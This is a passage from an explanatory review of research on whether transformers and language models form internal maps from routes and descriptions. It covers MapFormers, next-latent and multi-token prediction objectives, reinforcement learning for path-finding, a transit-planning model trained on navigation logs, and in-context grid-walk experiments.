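The standard transformer often made mistakes on sequences longer than those in training, and the planner solved at most 32% of the problems when it used rules extracted from the transformer's answers on long sequences. But the rules extracted from its answers on the training sequences were just as good as the stick-breaking transformer's, so stick-breaking attention mattered only for applying the rules over long sequences. The random-walk taxi model has a similar weakness on long rides.

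The STRIPS Transformer has the most built-in structure but gave the worst results. It can represent the rules exactly, but training often fails to find the right weights, so a suitable architecture does not guarantee that a network will learn the rules.

The planner did all the searching, and the networks did not have to infer missing steps, as models had to in Detkov and Thomson's worlds. Each rule covers one concrete action, so a rule for driving from A to B implies nothing about driving back. The networks generalised the effects of known actions to new combinations of facts, which is still enough to solve a vast number of new problems.

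### A position code that adds up the moves

An architecture can also make some of the missing inferences automatic. *MapFormers*, which Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, introduced, do this by changing how a transformer encodes position. Rotary encoding turns a token's vectors by an angle that grows by a fixed amount with each token, so it records how far apart two tokens are in the sequence. A MapFormer learns how much each token should change the angle and adds up the changes:

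θₜ = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ).

Here Δ is the movement the network assigns to a token, and ω sets the scale. The network has several such angles, which together can represent a position on a grid. If East is (1, 0), South is (0, −1), and West and North are their opposites, then the sequence East, South, West, North adds up to (0, 0). The code is then the same as at the start, so attention can retrieve the earlier input from that position.

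The researchers tested this on walks through grids with randomly placed objects. Each sequence alternates between moves and objects, and the network must name the object whenever the walk returns to a place. With one layer, MapFormers were right essentially 100% of the time on two-dimensional grids, compared with 46% for a transformer with rotary encoding. With four layers, the rotary transformer reached 82%. On longer walks with fewer objects, it fell to 68%, while the MapFormers stayed at 99% or above.

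The 82% suggests that even a standard transformer learns a good deal from the task itself. Because the objects change from walk to walk, it has to learn something about how moves combine. The architecture accounts for the remaining accuracy and for most of the reliability on longer walks. The architecture also needs the right number of dimensions. When Rambaud and colleagues allowed only one number for each token's movement, the network was still perfect on a line but scored 66% on a two-dimensional grid.

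The network learned some of the geometry. It assigned almost no movement to objects and opposite movements to opposite directions, although nobody had labelled the tokens as moves or objects. But it did not have to learn the commutative rule, because it adds movements together, and a sum is the same in any order.

That built-in rule limits where the method works. It suits an open grid on which each move always has the same effect, but on Manhattan's less regular streets, simply adding up the moves would gradually drift from the taxi's true position. Rambaud and colleagues' method can also represent maps in which the order of moves matters, such as family trees, but the network then has to combine the moves one by one and loses the speed of parallel processing. On ordinary English text, which has no such grid, a MapFormer predicted words only slightly better than a transformer with rotary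 encoding and showed no clear advantage in grammar.

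## Do other training objectives give a better map?

A MapFormer gets part of its geometry from its architecture. Researchers have also kept the standard transformer and changed what it has to predict during training. Their main worry is that next-token training does not directly train a transformer to summarise the route so far.

A recurrent network has to summarise the route so far, because it carries only a fixed-size vector from one token to the next. A transformer can use attention to look back at any earlier token, so its last layer needs to hold only enough information to predict the next turn. In Manhattan, that might be little more than the currently legal turns and the direction of the goal. If the exact intersection matters again one turn later, the transformer can recompute it from the earlier tokens.

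A transformer may still form a summary even if its training objective doesn't require one. The random-walk taxi model tracks the current position in its middle layers, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar summary in large language models. But the training loss doesn't guarantee that the summary is complete.

### What a complete summary contains

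A complete summary is called a *belief state*. Let X₁, …, X_T be the tokens of a route, and let bₜ be anything computed from the first t of them. Then bₜ is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future tokens,

E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T) | bₜ] = E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T) | X₁, …, Xₜ].

For example, f could be 1 if the taxi turns north within the next five moves and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows only bₜ can then forecast this, and anything else about the rest of the route, just as accurately as someone who has seen every turn. For a random walk through Manhattan, the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far are enough.

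When the position is uncertain, the belief state is a set of probabilities. For example, a taxi in the six-junction town (A, B and C above D, E and F) starts at a random junction, with each equally likely, and makes random legal moves. Its first move is East, so it started at A, B, D or E. A and D have two exits while B and E have three, so a taxi at A or D was more likely to go East. The taxi is now at B or E with probability 0.3 each, and at C or F with probability 0.2 each. If it then goes South, it must have been at B or C, and it is now at E or F with probability 0.5 each.

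Under this definition, a belief state has to be sufficient but doesn't have to be short. A full copy of the route therefore qualifies, even though two different routes to the same junction produce different copies.

### Predicting the next internal state

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues add a second task to next-token training. Let hₜ be the transformer's final vector after token t. A small extra network, the *dynamics model*, receives hₜ and the next token, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. For a taxi at B that turns South, it has to predict the vector that the transformer will produce at E. The method, called *NextLat*, minimises

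loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · (error in the predicted vector) + λ₂ · (error in the turns it implies).

The last term compares the turn probabilities that the output stage computes from the predicted vector with those it computes from the real vector. The dynamics model can also take its own predictions as input to predict further ahead. In the Manhattan experiment, it had to predict eight vectors ahead, given the true turns. After training, the researchers discard the dynamics model and use the transformer as usual.

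Training on the vector error alone would not work. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a transformer could make the next vector perfectly predictable by producing the same vector everywhere. It could then predict turns only from their overall frequencies. The next-token loss counteracts this. Teoh and colleagues also treat the real vector as a fixed target, so that training cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

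They prove that if a transformer predicts the next token perfectly and the dynamics model predicts the next vector perfectly, then hₜ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the route. The last vector before the final token gives that token's probabilities, so it is sufficient for predicting the rest of the route. If hₜ₊₁ is sufficient for predicting everything after it, then hₜ is too. This is because we can obtain from hₜ the probability of each next token and, for each one, the vector hₜ₊₁ that would follow, and together these give the probabilities of every possible future. The theorem only requires predicting one vector ahead, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses this one-step version in training language models.

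The theorem does not imply that routes to the same place get the same vector. A transformer could satisfy both conditions by storing the full route in its vector, since the dynamics model would only need to add the latest turn. Only the limited width of the vector and the simplicity of the dynamics model could favour a compact map, so experiments are needed to show whether the transformer learns one.

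### Results in Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on Vafa and colleagues' random walks, making six passes through the data for each objective. Besides next-token training and NextLat, they tried *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same point, and a variant that predicts those tokens jointly. NextLat and both multi-token objectives used predictions up to eight steps ahead.

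| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |
| True street plan | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | – |

The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the final vectors use. NextLat is best or joint best on every measure, but the margins vary a lot. NextLat and ordinary multi-token prediction both remove two thirds of the failures under random detours, so this gain doesn't depend on predicting vectors. NextLat is clearly ahead only on the compression score, where it removes about a sixth of the next-token model's shortfall.

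NextLat had a clearer advantage on path-star graphs given in the prompt, the task on which models trained to predict the next token learn only to follow an arm they have already entered. It solved nearly all new graphs at each of three sizes, while the multi-token methods did not. NextLat looked enough steps ahead to reach the goal from the centre.

### A clearer map with nearly the same behaviour

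Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of two of these networks, one trained with each objective. Both have the same design and processed about 28 billion tokens, so this is a well-matched comparison:

| Measure | Next token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections located at least 90% of the time | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Streets recovered by the probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Streets in the top five of the steering test | 39.7% | 17.5% |
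| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Error when steered by the goal compass | 17.3° | 17.6° |
| Stress rides that stay on the streets | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The street probe improved by almost 13 points. A small dynamics model can predict the next vector more easily if the current one already contains the neighbouring intersections, which would explain the gain. Detour success rose by only one point, which could easily be chance if the test used about 1,000 rides, as the repair experiment did. The compression scores are lower than those of Teoh and colleagues, probably because the two teams ran the test differently, so only the gaps within each table are meaningful.

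Behaviour may have changed little because the output stage doesn't use the extra street information to choose turns, even though the vector has to contain it for the dynamics model. A probe can't rule this out. The steering test does intervene on the network, and the NextLat model scored lower on it. Beckmann and colleagues attribute such drops to the test's artificial prompt and trust the probe more. Even so, the evidence for a clearer map mostly shows that the streets are easier to read from the activations.

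Better street knowledge also wouldn't improve the choice of route much, because the taxi models steer mainly by compass, and the compass did not improve. The new objective leaves the training routes unchanged, so they still contain almost none of the situations in which many detour rides fail.

Another possible reason is that the errors NextLat prevented may mostly have been brief ones, after which the network would have located the taxi correctly again. On difficult rides, the NextLat model ranked a wrong intersection first at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the next-token model. But it recovered within five moves in only 77.4% of cases, compared with 91.2%. Multiplying each error rate by the share of failed recoveries gives about 0.5 lasting errors per 1,000 steps for both networks. This estimate is rough because a long error may count at several steps.

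The discarded dynamics model might track state better than the transformer. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 12-token sequences of a puzzle in which each token rearranges five items, then tested them on 36-token sequences. The transformers failed, but the dynamics model trained alongside one of them was more than 95% accurate when it ran by itself after the first token. It would be worth testing whether a taxi model's dynamics model can track the taxi's position on rides where the transformer fails to.

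### What multi-token prediction does to the map

A model trained with multi-token prediction has to predict the second turn ahead without seeing the first. The networks in Detkov and Thomson's compositional training similarly had to predict a place without seeing the one before it. The multi-token model still generates routes one token at a time.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how multi-token prediction changes the vectors for routes. If two routes have different next tokens, next-token training tends to push their vectors apart. But if the routes have the same token two steps ahead, two-token training also moves both vectors toward making that token more probable, which pulls them together. The proof treats the network as approximately linear around its current weights, so it describes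 the direction of each update better than it describes the end result of training.

The researchers checked this on graphs of 100 nodes with six-layer transformers. They measured the similarity between vectors whose routes differed at the next token but shared the one after, then subtracted the similarity of random pairs. On a graph resembling a street network, the difference was about zero for the model trained to predict only the next token and 0.21 for the model trained to predict two tokens. The similarity between vectors for different routes that had reached the same place and had the same goal also rose, from 0.22 with next-token training to 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens.

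This pull can also strengthen steps that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues show it with two routes that meet only at the end:

```
A --> C --> E
B --> D --> E
```

Their model has one matrix that scores the next place and a second that converts those scores into scores for the place after. For a simple calculation, suppose the second matrix has already learned that C and D each lead to E, with a weight of 1, and that from A every place still has a probability of 0.2. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores for the next place after A as follows:

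| Next place from A | From the next-token loss | From the two-step loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (real) | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| D (no such step) | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A, B or E | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The two-step loss rewards anything that makes E more probable, and a step from A to D does that as well as a step from A to C. As the model becomes confident of E, this reward fades, and the next-token loss lowers the score for D again. In the researchers' trained model, though, the false step from A to D was stronger than after next-token training.

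The false steps were rare in the transformers. On the street-like graph, the probability of a given illegal shortcut rose from 0.00002 with next-token training to 0.00013 with four-token training, while the total probability of legal steps fell from 0.998 to 0.989. Errors accumulate over a route. If every step of a ten-step route were like the test cases, the chance of sampling only legal steps would fall from 98% to about 90%.

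### Correcting the shortcuts

In Zhong and colleagues' correction, *LSE-MTP*, the vector that the model predicts for E from A must also resemble the one that the transformer produces after going through C. Another loss term pulls the prediction towards the transformer's input vector for the correct token. On the street-like graph, LSE-MTP reduced the probability of a shortcut by more than a third, but shortcuts were still much more likely than with next-token training.

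The method resembles NextLat, but its prediction layers do not receive the intermediate token. At a junction where the taxi may turn east or south, the prediction that minimises the squared error is therefore an average of the two resulting vectors, which may not represent either place well. The theorem for NextLat doesn't cover this method, because it requires the dynamics model to receive each turn as input.

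The researchers also trained five networks of the same size on the Manhattan shortest paths, with 30 passes through the data. Their detour test replaces 1% of turns:

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.993 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| 4 tokens | 0.997 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
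| 8 tokens | 0.995 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| 4 tokens, corrected | 0.997 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
| 8 tokens, corrected | 0.998 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

These scores can't be compared with those for NextLat, because the training routes, the detour rate and the definition of compression all differ. Within the table, the corrected eight-token model improves compression and detour success by about two standard errors each. Its distinction precision falls by more than three standard errors, so the clearest change is that it became worse at telling different states apart. The standard errors are about what 1,000 test trials alone would produce, so they probably exclude variation between training runs.

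None of these networks comes close to learning a good map. Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model, trained only to predict the next token, did far better on compression and both distinction measures. That model was larger and was trained on far more data, but the gap is so wide that a new objective seems a poor substitute for more informative routes.

### How multi-token prediction can teach planning

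Multi-token prediction has a stronger record at choosing a path through a graph given in the prompt. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on path-star graphs with two arms. Next-token models chose the right arm half the time, no matter how much data they were trained on. Models that predicted one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples.

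The extra token makes it harder to succeed by following an arm from one node to the next, but this only partly explains why multi-token models do better. Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, which have no arm to follow because they branch at every intermediate node. Next-token models learned this task, but multi-token models did better in most settings, especially with little data.

To find out why, the researchers analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest version of the task. The graph has two arms of three nodes each, S–P–G and S–Q–H. The prompt lists the four edges, then the goal G, then the start S, and the model has to output P. A solution exists that works backwards:

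1. In the first layer, each token looks at the one just before it. The final S picks up G, and the G in the edge from P to G picks up P.
2. In the second layer, the final S, which now carries G, looks for G in the edge list and retrieves P.

Next-token training doesn't find this solution. While the second layer is untrained, it averages over all positions, so the model can improve its prediction of P only by attending more to the edge list, where P appears. The token just before S is always the goal and never P, so training weakens the connection the first layer needs.

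With two-token training, the model must also predict the token after P, which is G. In the simplified transformer, this second prediction comes directly from the first layer. The first layer therefore learns to look one token back, where G always is. The second layer can then learn the matching step.

The proof depends on conditions chosen to make it work. The goal comes immediately before the start, the second token to predict is the goal itself, and the extra prediction bypasses the second layer. Huang and colleagues found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger path-star graphs, so the mechanism isn't confined to the simplified model. But the mechanism searches an edge list in the prompt, which a taxi model doesn't have, so it doesn't explain how multi-token prediction could help a taxi model plan with streets stored in its weights.

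### Extracting a graph and handing it to a solver

In the taxi experiments, the transformer generates the route itself. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the transformer's representation into an explicit graph and uses a standard shortest-path program to plan the route.

The main environment is a room of 15 by 20 positions, each with one of only four colours. A transformer receives the colours and moves of a random walk and predicts the next colour. Many positions share a colour, so it has to use the history to work out where it is. Before it makes a prediction, a *discrete bottleneck* replaces its vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The prediction can use only this code and the next move, so the code has to summarise the past.

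After training, the researchers count how often each move leads from one code to another, and draw an edge wherever the count is high enough. To plan a route, they find the codes for the start and goal and run the solver on the resulting graph. Each test problem comes with a long random route that already reaches the goal, and a method succeeds if it finds a shorter one:

| Model and objective | Next colour correct | Shorter valid route found | Length relative to the shortest |
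|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| Bottleneck, next colour | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, next colour and next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, next three colours | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times |

The last three rows are the clearest evidence here that the training objective can determine whether a usable map forms. The networks used the same transformer and data, and predicted colours with almost the same accuracy. With the simplest objective, positions whose neighbours had the same colours shared a code. If two such positions are at opposite ends of the room, the extracted graph merges them into one place, which creates a shortcut between the two ends. Training the network to predict three colours ahead, or to predict the next code, forced it to give such positions different codes.

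The comparison with the standard transformer is less fair. The transformer had to generate 100 random walks and succeeded only if one reached the goal, while the other models had a solver. Dedieu and colleagues didn't try to extract a graph from the transformer's activations, though the taxi results suggest that this might have worked.

An explicit graph is also easy to change. When the researchers required routes to avoid a randomly chosen colour where possible, the solver still found optimal routes almost every time, with no further training. This is much like closing a street in the six-junction town. However, the solver does all the planning outside the transformer, so the experiment shows that the transformer learned a map but not that it can plan with one.

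### Learning from routes that the model tries itself

With all the objectives so far, the model learns from a fixed set of routes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own routes and receives a reward for good ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* applies this to the path-finding task from *ALPINE*, with place tokens and a one-layer transformer.

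The paper first shows what next-token training converges to if the prediction depends only on the target and the current place. The probability of each next place becomes its frequency in the training routes:

p(next | target, current) = N(target, current, next) / N(target, current).

The model therefore memorises which places occurred together, and, as in *ALPINE*, nothing in the loss makes it combine two routes.

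The researchers then continued training with *policy gradient*, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a path and gets a reward of 1 if the path is valid and 0 otherwise. They proved that this is equivalent to next-token training on the model's own valid paths. Any advantage therefore comes from exploration, in which the model sometimes finds valid paths that were not in the original data. In their experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs of places, while further training on the original routes lowered it.

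Policy gradient also reduced the variety of the paths. Suppose a taxi at B, bound for F, is equally likely to go east or south, both of which are correct. If it goes east and gets a reward, East becomes more likely, so the taxi tries it more often. Nothing in the reward restores the even split, and the model eventually settles on one path. In the experiments, the model ended with a single path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs declined as the variety disappeared.

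A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes. After training, the probability of a step is proportional to its original probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives the only correct final step a probability of 1%, training raises it to 7% for λ = 0.5 and to over 99% for λ = 0.1.

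*Q-learning* avoids this trade-off in theory. It trains each step's score to equal the immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. With a reward only for complete valid paths, the scores became uninformative and accuracy fell almost to zero. But when the model gained a point for reaching the target and lost one for every illegal step, the score for a step from j to k, with target i, approached

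A(j,k) + R(i,k) − 1

for every k other than the target. A and R are the complete adjacency and reachability matrices, including connections that no training route contained. In the earlier example with routes P–Q, P–T and Q–R–S, next-token training left a tie between Q, T, R and S as the next step from P towards S. Under Q-learning, Q gets a score of 1 and the other three get 0, so the model can join the two routes.

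This result holds only if the model keeps trying every combination of target, current place and next place. The training program also needs access to the graph to check whether each step is legal. Even policy gradient needs a checker for complete paths. The gains therefore come partly from information that ordinary routes don't contain, so they don't show that a better objective could extract the same map from the routes alone.

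Exploration also fails when the model never produces an answer that earns a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths in graphs listed in its prompt. With rewards for correct answers, the model learned to solve graphs with a degree and path length of 3 or 5, but not those where both were 10.

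## Do large language models form maps from routes and descriptions?

The language model in that last experiment had already been trained on ordinary text, and each prompt listed the graph it had to search. A large language model can also learn about a network from further training on the network's routes, from a walk or description in the prompt, or, for real places, from its original training text. These cases need separate tests because a model could use memory differently in each to answer as if it had a map.

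### Thirteen million transit plans

In *TransitLM*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on logs from Amap, a Chinese navigation service. The logs cover 12.9 million planning sessions from a single day in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu, and include 120,845 bus and subway stations. Each session gives the coordinates of an origin and a destination, followed by up to five routes from Amap's routing program, each written as a list of stations.

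The researchers started with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and gave every station its own token. They trained the models to predict the next token in the logs, then fine-tuned them on 30,000 questions with answers. The resulting model takes two pairs of coordinates and a question, such as how to get to a certain park, and writes the whole route without using a map.

A route is *connected* if each station and the next are neighbours on a line or linked by a transfer. *Exact match* is the share of connected routes with the same lines and stations as the route the traveller chose. The 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

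| Test | Connected | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| Coordinates only, no place names | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Three months later | 97.1% | 69.9% |
| Origins in the 5% of areas with fewest requests | 89.8% | 38.2% |
| Trained on 6.25% of the sessions | 94.0% | 49.9% |

An exact-match rate of 71% is better than it looks, because many trips have several reasonable routes. Even when Guo and colleagues gave three general-purpose models the routing program's own suggestions, those models matched the traveller's choice only 72% to 73% of the time.

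However, the training data also included map-like information. Besides the sessions, the corpus contains about a million descriptions of stations and lines, which give a line's stops in order, a station's coordinates and places reachable from it. These descriptions may not be essential. One version of the model was trained without the main training stage, on a quarter of the sessions rewritten as questions and answers. Its training apparently included none of the descriptions, yet 97.3% of its routes were connected.

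### Could these tests detect a map?

Each station token names a place, so a model can keep a route connected using only a transition table. Routes in the corpus average 13.6 stops, so a model that listed a wrong neighbour about once in 400 steps would score 97% on connectivity. The high connectivity is good evidence that the model learned which stations are neighbours, but it doesn't reveal much about how the model plans.

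Reaching the right destination is harder. Guo and colleagues removed every test question whose origin and destination appeared together in the training sessions, but they matched places by name rather than by station. The commutes of two people who live on the same street and work in neighbouring offices would therefore count as different trips, even if they took the same bus. The corpus also has more than 100 sessions per station on average, so a position–goal table could probably supply most of the test routes, as it could for the taxi models.

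The test with coordinates alone shows that the model can find stations near a given point. But the training sessions pair coordinates with boarding stations, so the model could have memorised which station serves which area.

Memorised routes explain the drop in little-used areas better than a map does. The line descriptions presumably cover quiet lines as fully as busy ones, so if the model planned routes using a map built from them, its performance should depend less on how often people travel in an area. This is only weak evidence, because travellers' choices may also be harder to predict in little-used areas.

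Guo and colleagues suggest that the model does more than reproduce routes. Among its connected routes that differed from the traveller's, only 34.5% exactly matched another of Amap's suggestions for the same trip. That comparison can't rule out memorization, since the model never received those suggestions. It could produce a route that Amap didn't suggest by joining parts of memorized routes, or by making a mistake.

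Another test left Beijing out of the fine-tuning, and exact match for Beijing fell only from 70.5% to 64.5%. But the main training corpus still included Beijing, so the model had already seen its routes. None of these tests forces the model off its route, closes a station, or withholds a connection from both the routes and the descriptions.

### Why coordinates are not connections

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, did include detours. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on an invented city, 100 kilometres across, with a road every kilometre and 1,024 named places. They first used texts that gave the distance and direction between pairs of places, then texts that gave shortest paths, weighted by the speed of each road, as instructions such as "go east on r₃ for 3 km".

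After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the other pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A nonlinear probe could read the coordinates of places it had not been fitted on with an average error of about 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before this training.

Good coordinates were not enough for the model to find the shortest paths. Xia and colleagues left 200 places out of the path training but kept them in the distance training. The model never produced the exact shortest path between two of these places, though its paths headed roughly the right way and ended about 10 kilometres from the goal. When the training included paths between these places and the others, the model got 83.6% of the paths among the 200 exactly right.

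For the detour test, the researchers took 10,000 paths that the model had predicted correctly and changed one step in each. When they switched the traveller to a different road, the model next chose an available road only 11.9% of the time. The routes ended 27 kilometres from the goal on average. The model recovered better at places where training routes often turned, which suggests it had learned familiar stretches of road rather than the whole network.

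Yet a probe could predict the traveller's coordinates at each step of the model's own paths with R² = 0.99. Scale partly explains the apparent conflict. The average error was 3 kilometres, which is small in a city 100 kilometres wide but large enough to leave several roads in doubt when there is a road every kilometre.

Even perfect coordinates would not show which places connect. If each of the small town's seven streets could be either open or missing, the same six junctions would allow 2⁷ = 128 street plans, all with identical coordinates. A probe that located every junction perfectly would score the same on all of them. Evidence of connections has to come from a test of where moves lead, like the steering test on the taxi model.

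### Walks through a grid of words

A prompt can also introduce a new network to a model without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk through the grid as a list of words, and measured how much probability it assigned to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

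They also averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. With a long enough walk, these averages formed a recognisable grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation. To measure the change, the researchers used the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ A(i,j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average vector for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, so Park and colleagues inferred that the model first organises the words and then uses that organisation to predict the next step.

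The old layout can remain alongside the new one. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest directions still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

There is a simpler way to continue a random walk, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came next. Park and colleagues considered this. If a walk visited n words uniformly at random, the chance that it had already visited the current one after l steps would be

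1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For 25 words, the formula gives an accuracy of 87% after 50 steps and 98% after 100. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, so the researchers rejected copying as an explanation. But the formula describes a perfect copier that needs only one example. A second version requires two examples, and neither version allows for copying that becomes more reliable as the walk gets longer.

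*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues for the copying explanation. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Successive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this rule always gives a legal step. Disabling the heads that form these circuits made the model much worse at the task.

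The grid-like layout could be a by-product of such copying. To see how, give each junction in the small town its own vector, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, then add to each the average of its neighbours' original vectors. A head that copies the preceding word's vector into the current one would do something similar over a long walk. The inner products of the new vectors are:

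| Distance between junctions | Inner product |
|---|---|
| One street | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Two streets | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Three streets | 0 |

A single round of averaging therefore makes similarity fall with distance, without any route planning or chaining of streets. Park and colleagues have some causal evidence for the layout, since editing the activations along its main directions affected the model's accuracy. But the same edits could disturb the copying, so this doesn't settle whether the model needs the layout as a whole.

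Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used Gemma-2-27B and a grid of 36 words to try to rule out copying. After giving the model walks of up to 1,024 words, they tested it on five-word walks that shared no run of four words with the context. The model clearly favoured neighbours on the grid over other words, and including the exact test walk once near the beginning of the context made almost no difference.

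This control rules out copying long passages but not copying single steps. A grid of 36 words has 60 connections, or 120 steps counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 words contains each step about eight times, which would give an induction circuit plenty of examples to copy.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on grids of 9 and 16 words with models of up to about 3 billion parameters. They plot accuracy alongside the share of steps at which the current word has already had a successor once, and the share at which it has had one twice. They rightly treat these shares as showing when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model can learn. When a walk first reaches a word, there is no earlier successor to copy, but going back to the previous word is always a legal step. A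 model that had learned that the connections run both ways could use this, so performance on first visits would be more informative than the overall score.

### Using the grid for another task

A model that has a map should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

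They first tested a very small change in where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models did well in the first condition and much worse in the second, although their activations reflected the grid equally well in both.

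In a new task, the researchers followed the walk in the prompt with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a given word. The walk never goes directly between the given word and the answer, so the model can't find the answer by copying a word that came right after the given word in the walk.

The open models mostly failed. Their best results included about 40% on the 16-word grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. A model could score 33% on either rule by guessing. For one step, it could choose a random neighbour from the walk. For two steps, only eight pairs of words fit the rule, and the prompt shows six of them, which use 12 of the 16 words. One of the four remaining words is in the question, so the model could guess among the other three.

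When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the same models scored above 75% on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself was not the main problem. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations formed during the walk are largely *inert*, meaning they are present but the model can't use them for the new task. A layout that is inert in this sense does not count as a map under the definition used here.

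But the task requires more than knowing the connections. A walk through a square grid doesn't show which way is down, and rotating or reflecting the grid gives eight layouts that fit the walk equally well, so the model has to work out the right one from the examples. Asking for a path between two words would test knowledge of the connections more directly.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout. These models date from 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

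### Relations stated in words

Language models seem to use descriptions more easily than walks. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short prompts that stated two relationships between three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The larger models could usually infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

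A model could do this by giving each person a position in a family tree as it processes the prompt, as a traveller might update coordinates after every turn. Or it could store the two links separately and combine them when it reaches the question. To find out which, Qin and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then replaced the activations for the second statement in the original prompt with those for the same statement in the new prompt. The statement has the same words in both prompts, but any position the model computed for Carol would differ.

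If the model used such positions, it should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. It usually still treated her as Alice's granddaughter, so it had stored separate links and combined them later. Some answers did shift towards the second prompt, especially in family trees.

This is a list of links that some mechanism combines to produce new answers, so it meets the modest standard for a map set out at the start. The evidence is also causal. But the prompts contain only two links, so the model doesn't need to search, and the result doesn't show that a model could find its way through a town described the same way.

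Edits to the stored links could also make a model's answers inconsistent. In one edit, the researchers changed only the information used to retrieve Alice's name. The models still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. A model may therefore store what looks like one relationship separately for each direction of questioning.

Earlier tests of descriptions used much weaker models, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. CogEval (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) described graphs in words and asked models to plan paths through them. The models often proposed impossible routes or went round in loops. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 navigated squares and rings less accurately when the prompt gave the whole layout first than when it revealed the layout step by step.

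### What models know about real cities

For real places, a model may not need a walk or description. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of real places from Llama 2 models' activations for their names. As with the taxi model, some of this geography may come from simple word statistics.

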